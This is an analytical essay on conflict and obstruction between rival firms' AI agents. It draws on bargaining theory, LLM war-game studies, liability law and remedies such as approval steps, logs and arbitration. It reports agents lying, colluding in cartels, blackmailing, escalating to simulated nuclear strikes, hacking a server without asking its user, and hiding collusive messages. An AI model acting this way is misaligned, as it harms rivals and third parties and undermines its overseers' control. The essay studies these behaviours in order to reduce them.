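Suppose two agents, A and B, are fighting over an order worth $100,000. A has spent $100,000 on the fight and B has spent $90,000. If B gives up, it loses its $90,000. If it spends another $20,000 and A then gives up, B wins the order and loses only $10,000 overall. But once B has spent the extra $20,000, A faces the same choice between giving up and spending more.

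Ignoring sunk costs, meaning money already spent, doesn't stop this race. B would be paying $20,000 for a chance at $100,000, which looks worthwhile if B thinks A is more than 20% likely to quit. An agent that judges each step correctly can still lose far more than the order is worth if it doesn't consider at the start how long the race might last. A person or agent that also wants to recover past losses would be even less likely to stop.

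### Why rivals fight instead of settling

A fight wastes money that the two sides could have shared. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives three reasons why states that know this may still go to war: they have private information, they can't commit to a deal, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

If firms A and B dispute a patent worth 1,000, and each has an even chance of winning a fight that would cost each of them 200, then fighting is worth 300 to each on average. Both do better under any agreement that gives each more than 300, so A's share could be anything between 300 and 700.

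Private information can prevent an agreement. Suppose only A knows how strong its evidence is. With strong evidence, A would win a fight 70% of the time and accept no less than 500. With weak evidence, it would win 30% of the time and accept 100. B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evidence is strong. If B offers 500, A will accept either way, and B will keep 500. If B offers 100, A will accept if its evidence is weak, leaving B with 900. If the evidence is strong, A will refuse, and B can expect 100 from the fight. The low offer therefore gives B 700 on average, so B makes it despite the one-in-four chance of a fight.

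If A's evidence is strong, telling B so won't prevent the fight, because A would say the same if its evidence were weak and B has no way to tell the difference. B may also not know whether A's agent is trying to outperform B rather than maximise A's own profit. B's agent may then make an offer that a profit-maximiser would accept, and A may unexpectedly refuse it.

Two agents can end up fighting even when neither has secrets, because one can't commit to keeping a promise. Suppose A would win 80% of the time today, so a fight now is worth 600 to it. B is about to buy other patents that will cut A's chance to 30%. B could promise A 650 next year in return for peace, but by then B would give up at most 500 to avoid a fight. If A can't hold B to the promise, A does better by attacking now.

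The same problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. If whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time, each firm expects 600 from doing so. A settlement would have to give the two firms 1,200 in total to keep both peaceful, but the patent is worth only 1,000. The agents on Anthropic's shared server were in a similar position because each could lock the others out, but some still agreed on truces.

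Firms have one advantage over states here, because a court can enforce a contract between them. A licence agreement could make B pay the 650. But a promise not to sabotage a rival's software is harder to enforce than a promise to pay, because a contract is much less useful against acts that nobody can trace.

The third reason is that some stakes can't be divided. If a hospital insists on a single supplier, only one firm can win its order. In principle the firms could still share the order's value by tossing a coin or by one paying the other to withdraw. Fearon thought indivisibility a weak explanation for war because states can usually find such side payments. It may matter more for firms, since competition law generally forbids a bidder from paying its rival to drop out. Without that ban the firms might fight less, but the hospital would lose the benefit of a second bid.

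### Racing to commit

In the patent dispute with even odds, A wants B to accept a small share. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. If A shows B that A's agent will fight rather than take less than 650, B does best to accept 350, because a fight is worth only 300 to B.

B can do the same, so each firm has a reason to commit before the other does. The table shows the outcomes if the firms decide at the same time and split the patent's value equally when neither commits.

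| | B stays flexible | B commits to 650 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A 500, B 500 | A 350, B 650 |
| **A commits to 650** | A 650, B 350 | A 300, B 300 |

A gains 150 by committing if B stays flexible and loses 50 if B has also committed. Committing is therefore worthwhile for A unless it thinks B is more than 75% likely to commit. If neither can observe the other, a stable outcome is for each to commit with 75% probability. They then fight 56% of the time and average 387.5 each, although both would get 500 if neither committed.

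Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) that an agent that thinks carefully before committing may find that its rival has already committed, and then have to give way. This rewards agents for committing early, when they know least about what the other side wants or will do.

A human manager finds it hard to convince a rival that they won't back down, because the rival knows they can change their mind. A firm that uses an AI agent could publish the agent's instructions and lock them for the length of a dispute. This would make the commitment easier to believe, but if the rival had already done the same, neither agent could withdraw. Leaving the instructions unlocked avoids that risk but gives the rival less reason to believe them.

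### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mainly used simulated military crises to test how language models escalate conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight agents played the leaders of invented countries for 14 simulated days. All eight agents in a run used the same model. Each day they chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios.

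Rivera and colleagues scored actions by severity, from minus 2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. Even in the scenario with no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score per country rose from about 10 to 26. Military capacity grew in every scenario, whichever model was used. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day. But most increases from the start to the end of the runs were not statistically significant, and these models are now several generations old.

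*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and gave them more opportunity to bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

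At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. Players could choose from eight kinds of concession but never chose one. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

Deadlines appeared to strongly affect how far GPT-5.2 escalated. In open-ended games, it was restrained and lost all four against other models. In games with a time limit, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, a firm that has only tested its agent early in a sales quarter might not know how the agent behaves on the last day if it is behind target.

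The 95% figure needs careful interpretation. Payne's simulation sometimes randomly replaced a player's nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, points out that these accidents could only make an action more aggressive. They occurred 46 times, in 86% of the games. Two of the three games that reached full nuclear war did so because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the highest level. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

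These accidents resemble the mistakes that start feuds between tit-for-tat players, except that they could never restore peace. They are a fair model of some failures, such as an agent accidentally sending the same complaint a hundred times. But because of them, Payne's results are a poor measure of how much escalation the models chose.

### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because they want opponents to believe them. A model that learned from these texts might therefore be more aggressive than real leaders are in private.

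League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players act as two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe any move they liked. The players found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. But the players used nuclear weapons when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

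This fits the earlier finding that an objective such as "beat B" makes retaliation more attractive. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also caution that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, with no set goals at first and no fixed menu of moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

Payne's scoring rules probably also contributed. In this zero-sum contest, the player that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession therefore usually fell behind, so avoiding concessions may have been sensible play rather than a sign of a hostile model.

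### From war games to business

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about human leaders in a crisis. This criticism matters less for firms' agents, which are language models themselves. But a commercial dispute differs from a nuclear crisis because A and B can both profit from peace, a court can order one to compensate the other, and either can leave the market without being destroyed. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also notes that Payne's scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing attack or annihilation, and that he didn't use the developers' strongest models.

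The language of a simulation may also affect escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of other languages could make models more restrained. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) recorded more than 108,000 actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland and found that emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. Its measure of escalation included economic pressure, which is closer than a missile launch to what a firm might do.

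Agents have been less hostile in experiments with business games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce, as A and B do in the sensor market. The agents tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and the prompt didn't present the game as zero-sum. Cooperation in such a game usually means collusion. The agents also had no way to damage each other's business, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to sabotage.

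Communication seems to reduce conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had models choose repeatedly between attacking and waiting, and found that communication lowered conflict by 22.5 points. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that play was more stable when agents could exchange cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. One of its games is between chief executives who compete for market share without knowing when the game will end. But the agents in Vending-Bench Arena could also send one another non-binding messages, and they still broke their price agreements.

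Together, these experiments suggest that a firm's choice of objective and the rules of the contest can greatly change how far an agent escalates. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often A's agent would escalate a dispute over sensors. For that, they would need a business simulation in which obstruction is possible but costly, peace is profitable, and some apparent attacks are accidents.

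### Speed, similar agents and readable reasoning

Retaliation can be a better deterrent when it comes quickly. Suppose A and B have only a 30% chance of still being rivals in a year. If B could respond to obstruction only once a year, the weight on the next period would be 0.3, below the 0.375 needed to deter A, so A would obstruct. If B could respond every month, the weight would be about 0.90, well above what is needed to deter A.

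Speed also brings mistakes sooner. If each agent makes an error in 1% of exchanges, two agents that deal with each other once a week will have roughly one misunderstanding a year. At one exchange a minute, they will have one about every 50 minutes. Speed is most dangerous when agents retaliate automatically. Without forgiveness, they could exchange 480 reprisals during an eight-hour night while their managers slept. With the forgiving rule, speed would do little damage because a typical feud would last only four minutes.

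Similar agents may predict each other more easily, but this doesn't always lead to peace. When Claude Sonnet 4 played a copy of itself in Payne's experiment, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, and the two games had different scenarios, but both results are consistent with the idea that playing a model against a copy of itself amplifies whatever tendency it already has.

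If an agent expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice, it has a good reason not to commit to 650 in the patent dispute, because both would get 500 by staying flexible and only 300 by committing. This reasoning fails if the firms have given their copies different objectives or information.

Readable reasoning could help most when private information is the cause of conflict. If A's agent could show B the evidence behind its patent claim, B would know whether to offer 500 or 100, and they could avoid a fight. Refusing to show it would suggest a weak case, although A might have an honest reason to refuse, such as protecting a trade secret.

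B would also need to trust that what it read was the agent's real reasoning. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. A record of honest behaviour in small disputes may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a large one. Accurate information can also make conflict worse. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents correctly recognised its restraint and exploited it. If B could read that A's agent would always give in to avoid a fight, B would have a strong reason to threaten one.

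## Which rules and designs reduce obstruction?

Firm A has more reason to restrain its agent if A has to pay for the harm the agent does to firm B. An AI agent owns nothing and isn't a legal person, so B has to sue a person or company instead, usually the firm that deployed the agent or the developer that made it.

### Who answers for an agent's acts?

Firms that blame their software have had little success. After Air Canada's website chatbot promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

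American law reaches a similar result by treating the agent as a tool. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, describes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every state also has a law that lets software make a binding contract without human review. If A's agent signs an exclusive deal with a chip maker, the deal probably binds A.

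A federal appeals court took the same view of agents in August 2026. Amazon had obtained an order to keep out the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court lifted the order because the agent "is a tool, not a person". The court treated the user, not Perplexity, as having accessed Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. By that reasoning, if A's agent logged in to B's ordering system, A would be accessing it. But the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could owe damages under other laws.

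### When a rule requires intent

Treating the agent as a tool works well when B only has to prove what happened, but less well when B has to prove what somebody intended, as it often must in obstruction cases.

To prove attempted monopolisation in the United States, B must show that A specifically intended to gain a monopoly and had a dangerous chance of succeeding. If A's agent persuades a chip maker to break its contract with B, B usually must show that A knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it. The federal hacking law covers intentional access. Defamation is often easier to prove, because a private person generally needs to show only that the publisher was careless, though a public figure must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

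Suppose A's manager tells the agent to win a hospital's order and goes on holiday, and the agent breaks into B's server. The manager didn't intend a break-in, and the law doesn't treat a tool as having intentions. Stockopedia reports that one of the judges in the Perplexity case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Companies normally acquire intent through their staff. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how courts hold a company responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and attribute senior officers' intentions to the company. These rules don't help B if no employee knew about the break-in.

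B may still find evidence of intent in the agent's instructions or in what A did afterwards. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that courts may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it. If A's manager later learns of the break-in and keeps the order, A will find it harder to plead ignorance. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*, from a discussion among legal experts in Washington, that some criminal laws require only recklessness.

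B could also argue that A was negligent, which requires no intent. But American and English courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as lost orders. The difficulty over intent therefore matters more to a rival firm than to someone an AI system has physically injured.

California's AB 316 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to *As AI-Agent Liability Lands on Deployers* (2026), a press release from the software vendor Bodaty. This removes an excuse, but it probably doesn't establish intent where another rule requires it. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two US senators announced in October 2026, could make firms that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something. The bill is not yet law, and it wouldn't cover baseless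 complaints or chip hoarding because neither involves hacking.

### What developers may owe

B may prefer to sue the developer, which often has more money than A. English law may be moving in B's favour. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, issued a statement on harm from AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

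The statement doesn't bind courts, and it concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the statement also leaves open how to treat agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and who is responsible when several AI systems contribute to the damage. A dispute between A's and B's agents could easily raise both questions.

In the United States, a claimant can argue that an AI system is a defective product. A federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against a chatbot company in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, a bill summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, would apply product liability to AI systems in general. The firm using the system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Under that bill alone, A would face little risk of liability if its unmodified agent attacked B without being told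 to. Shapira and colleagues also mention unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a developer hand over profits it had gained unfairly at others' expense.

Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and that OpenAI is contesting the case. The law firm also describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may settle whether the customer or the provider pays, but a rival harmed by the AI never agreed to it.

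### How likely does punishment have to be?

When obstruction costs 100 in the sensor market and only A obstructs, A gains 225. Suppose a court would fine A 1,000 if A were caught. The expected fine is 1,000 times the chance of being caught, so it exceeds the gain only if that chance is above 22.5%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the penalty.

| If caught, A pays | Amount | Chance of being caught must exceed |
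|---|---|---|
| B's loss | 500 | 45% |
| A fixed fine | 1,000 | 22.5% |
| Three times B's loss, as in American antitrust cases | 1,500 | 15% |

Making A hand over only its gain of 225 would never deter it, because A would break even at worst.

An agent that maximises its firm's profit lead over a rival is harder to deter than one that maximises only its own firm's profit. Obstruction adds 225 to A's profit and takes 500 from B's, so it raises A's lead by 725. A fine of 1,000 would deter A's agent only if the chance of being caught exceeded 72.5%. If the agent's score leaves out fines, a fine can deter obstruction only by influencing the managers who decide what the agent may do.

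A penalty also can't take more than the wrongdoer owns. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that capable agents should operate through their own companies, which it calls A-corps, whose owners would have limited liability. If A's agent worked through a company with assets of 300, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 75%. According to the paper, existing law can still hold the owners liable in some cases.

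It also argues that punishing the owner deters nothing when preventing the harm wasn't feasible. This is true once the agent is running, but the owner also decides whether to use an agent and how much to let it do. An expected fine could change those decisions even if the owner couldn't have stopped the particular act.

### Identification and logs

Before a court can punish A, B has to notice the harm, trace it to A and prove what happened. If B succeeds at these steps 60%, 30% and 70% of the time, the overall chance of punishment is 12.6%, which is too low for a fine of 1,000 to deter A. If requiring agents to identify themselves raised the chance of tracing the harm from 30% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 33.6%, and the same fine would deter A.

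Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. But Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon said it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill under which NIST, the American standards agency, would write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

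An agent that intends to obstruct a rival is unlikely to identify itself, so *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. This would protect B's ordering system better than its reputation, because an agent could still post a review or write to a supplier under an invented human name, as the agent in AISI's test did.

Logs are mainly useful as evidence. A record of an agent's instructions and actions could show that its complaint was meant to delay B, or that it had nothing to do with an outage B blames on it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, evidence and causation will probably be central to disputes about AI, so record-keeping is a useful safeguard. But a firm that fears what its logs might reveal has a reason to keep fewer. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records and report certain incidents,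 according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

### Objectives and permissions

A's managers can also make obstruction less likely before any harm occurs. The simplest step is to leave B out of the agent's objective, since an agent that maximises A's lead over B will put far more resources into obstruction than one that maximises A's profit. But a profit-maximising agent still has an incentive to obstruct B when doing so takes few resources, and a market-share target reintroduces the comparison with B.

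Changing a model's training can also reduce obstruction. Anderson notes that Anthropic traced its models' lies, cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena partly to business training and partly to training that made them resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. The model still formed some cartels in Andon Labs' other business simulations, so Anderson overstates the improvement when he writes that the behaviour disappeared. Leaving the training out may also make an agent easier for a rival to cheat.

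Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, whatever its goal. Suppose 60 chips are for sale and A normally uses 30. If A's payment system lets the agent buy only 10% more than usual, it can buy 33 chips and must leave 27 for B. The cap could hurt A in a real shortage, so a manager would need to be able to raise it.

Permissions work only if somebody sets them correctly. In several of the break-ins of 2026, agents had internet access that their developers thought they had blocked. Narrow permissions also do little to prevent harm that needs only ordinary tools. For example, an agent that can send email can threaten B's engineer or mislead a hospital.

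### Approval and the duty to ask

A person should approve every lawsuit, official complaint, public accusation and supply cut-off. These acts are hard to undo, and they are rare enough at most firms that checking them all takes little time.

Approval also affects liability. A manager who approves a baseless complaint knows about it, which helps B prove human intention where it might otherwise be unable to. A cynical firm might therefore prefer not to know what its agent is doing. Courts could remove that advantage by treating the lack of an approval step as negligent in itself, at least where negligence law allows B to recover its losses.

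There is little evidence on how well human approval of agents' actions works. Bodaty sells software that holds back an agent's important actions until a named person approves them, but its press release gives no figures on how much harm this prevents. A manager who reads only the agent's summary may approve a false accusation in good faith. Approval also can't protect a rival if the manager wants to obstruct it.

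An agent should also have to ask before it undoes another agent's work. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an invented case from a Singapore discussion paper. A personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, but the server with her data is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

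In many of the successful runs of Anthropic's shared-server experiment, agents asked for a person to step in. If agents are required to ask, they also need a rule for when nobody answers. For example, if agents from rival firms A and B share a hospital's server, each could be allowed to repair its own files but required to leave the other's alone until a person replies. B could abuse this rule by making one conflicting change after another, so that A's agent spent all its time waiting. A deadline after which the hospital decides would limit the delay.

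### A contact channel and an arbitrator

A's managers can question their own agent about an outage, but not B's agent. The two firms could agree on an address where either agent can report a problem and ask for an explanation. If a faulty cable takes down B's ordering page, B's agent can ask A's agent for its log before retaliating. The firms could also appoint an arbitrator for disputes that the agents can't settle. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) includes a way of adjudicating conflicts in its list of rules that a society of agents needs.

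An arbitrator can examine evidence that A doesn't want to show B. In the patent dispute where only A knows how strong its evidence is, B makes a low offer and risks a fight. If a trusted arbitrator told B how strong the evidence was, B could adjust its offer and avoid every fight. B's average result would rise from 700 to 800, so B should be willing to pay up to 100 for the arbitrator's help.

An arbitrator without power may achieve little, like the management in Vending-Bench Arena, which never acted on a complaint. Complaints can also become a form of obstruction, as GPT-5.6 Sol's complaint about Claude Opus 5 in the Arena suggests. Making firms pay for baseless complaints would discourage this.

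### Written bans and outside enforcement

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how much difference enforcement makes. Two agents ran firms that could each produce the same two goods, and in every round they chose how much of each to make. The agents couldn't message each other, but they could collude by each specialising in one good and leaving the other to the rival.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents simply maximised profit. Under the second, each agent's prompt also contained a ban on collusion and market division. Under the third, a conventional program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, and another program imposed penalties. The penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with suspension from the market as a last resort. Firms could earn relief from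 fines by competing again, and every agent received a notice of its status each round.

Each set of rules had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each good's market with the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
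|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Written instructions can work better than this, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, where an explicit instruction more than halved the blackmail rate, but a firm shouldn't rely on them alone.

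Knowing about the penalties was not enough to make the agents obey. The enforcement program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The result may also look better than it is, because the program watched for specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure success. An agent could have learned to avoid these signs while keeping output low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real business.

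The experiment tested collusion, so only part of the result applies to obstruction. The same deterrence calculation applies to A, in that the chance of detection times the penalty must match the gain. The result also gives some reason to think that an outside penalty can restrain agents that ignore a written rule. But the chance of detection would be lower for obstruction, because a sabotaged server or an anonymous accusation may leave no traces that lead to A, whereas collusion in this market left traces in public data.

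The experiment's detector might also miss obstruction that does affect the market. It measured concentration as the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. When A obstructs B and makes 35 of the 55 sensors, concentration rises only to 0.54. The experiment's rules allowed relief from penalties at any concentration up to 0.65.

### Agreements that agents could make binding

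Firms in a lasting rivalry can deter each other by threatening future retaliation. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that players who meet only once could also cooperate if each submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

Suppose A and B each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, do not obstruct. Otherwise, obstruct." When obstruction costs 100, both firms refrain and each earns 900. If A submitted any other program, B's program would obstruct, and A could earn at most 525. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium. B doesn't need to trust A or wait for a chance to punish it, because B's program already includes the punishment.

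Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space in the code would start a conflict. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a more tolerant program that simulates its rival and copies the resulting move. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each refrains without simulating in a small share of cases, such as 5%. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. Against this program, a rival that always obstructed would earn 555 on average, compared with 900 for refraining.

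This works only if B reads the program that A actually runs, and A cannot change it or act outside it. Language-model agents fit these assumptions badly. Their behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, memory and incoming messages, and few developers would let a rival inspect all of these. Even with a complete copy, B might not be able to predict what the agent would do.

A small conventional program could handle a simpler promise, in which each firm puts down a deposit that goes to the other firm if an arbitrator finds obstruction. If the arbitrator would catch half of all violations, a deposit above 450 would make A's expected loss larger than its gain of 225.

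Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider a more modest agreement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if neither principal is worse off, however their agents would otherwise have bargained. Two principals may be able to make such an improvement by changing their agents' instructions, even if they can't predict how the agents will bargain.

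In the patent dispute with even odds, if both firms commit to demanding 650, they fight at a cost of 200 each and get 300 each on average. If they agreed to replace any fight with a quick arbitration that had the same odds but cost only 20 each, they would get 480 each on average when both commit.

The cheaper procedure could hurt A, even though it seems to help both firms. If A commits and B gives way to avoid an expensive fight, A gets 650. If a fight costs only 20, B does better to commit as well, and A gets only 480. A might therefore reject the cheaper procedure.

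The solution is to tell both agents to bargain as if a fight still cost 200. B's agent then gives way in the same situations as before, so A keeps its 650, and each firm saves 180 whenever the agents would have fought. If each agent commits 75% of the time, the average result rises from 387.5 to about 489.

Each firm must be able to check that the other's agent follows this instruction. If A secretly gave its agent the true cost, the agent would always commit, and A would average 522.5 against an honest B. The agents must also treat the new situation as equivalent to the old one. A language model whose prompt mentions cheap arbitration may become more aggressive even if it is instructed not to.

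### Making peace without fixing prices

All these ways of reducing conflict could also support a cartel. A and B could submit programs that each hold output down as long as the other does the same. A contact channel could carry price proposals as easily as questions about outages.

In the worked example, the hospitals' consumer surplus is 1,800 if the firms compete peacefully, 1,250 if both obstruct and 1,012.5 if they collude. If both firms are obstructing, a channel that ends the obstruction helps hospitals on average as long as the chance that it leads to collusion is below about 70%. If only A is obstructing, the limit is about 37%. If the firms are already competing peacefully, the channel can only hurt hospitals in this simple model. A regulator should therefore be more willing to permit a channel after a series of incidents than before any have occurred.

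The design of the channel can lower the risk of collusion. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, says that agents need free-form communication to handle varied tasks, but that it allows secret collusion, including through messages hidden in ordinary text. A and B could instead use a fixed form with fields for the time of an incident, the affected system and the requested repair, and keep copies for the competition authority. The form would be awkward for unusual disputes, which could go to the arbitrator. The form also wouldn't stop collusion through public prices, which Anthropic's agents managed without private messages, so the authority would still have to watch the market.

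Restraint can also reduce a firm's earnings if the firm adopts it alone. When obstruction is cheap, a firm that never retaliates against a persistent obstructor earns less than one that does. But the victim earns more by holding back if obstruction is expensive enough, so an agent that retaliates in that case wastes its principal's money.

Some measures are worthwhile for A whatever B does. Requiring approval for public accusations protects A from lawsuits, and good logs help A prove its innocence. A second chip supplier makes A a less rewarding target. A's managers may be reluctant to accept other measures, such as registration and binding arbitration, unless B accepts them too. A hospital group could solve this by requiring both from every firm that bids for its sensor order.
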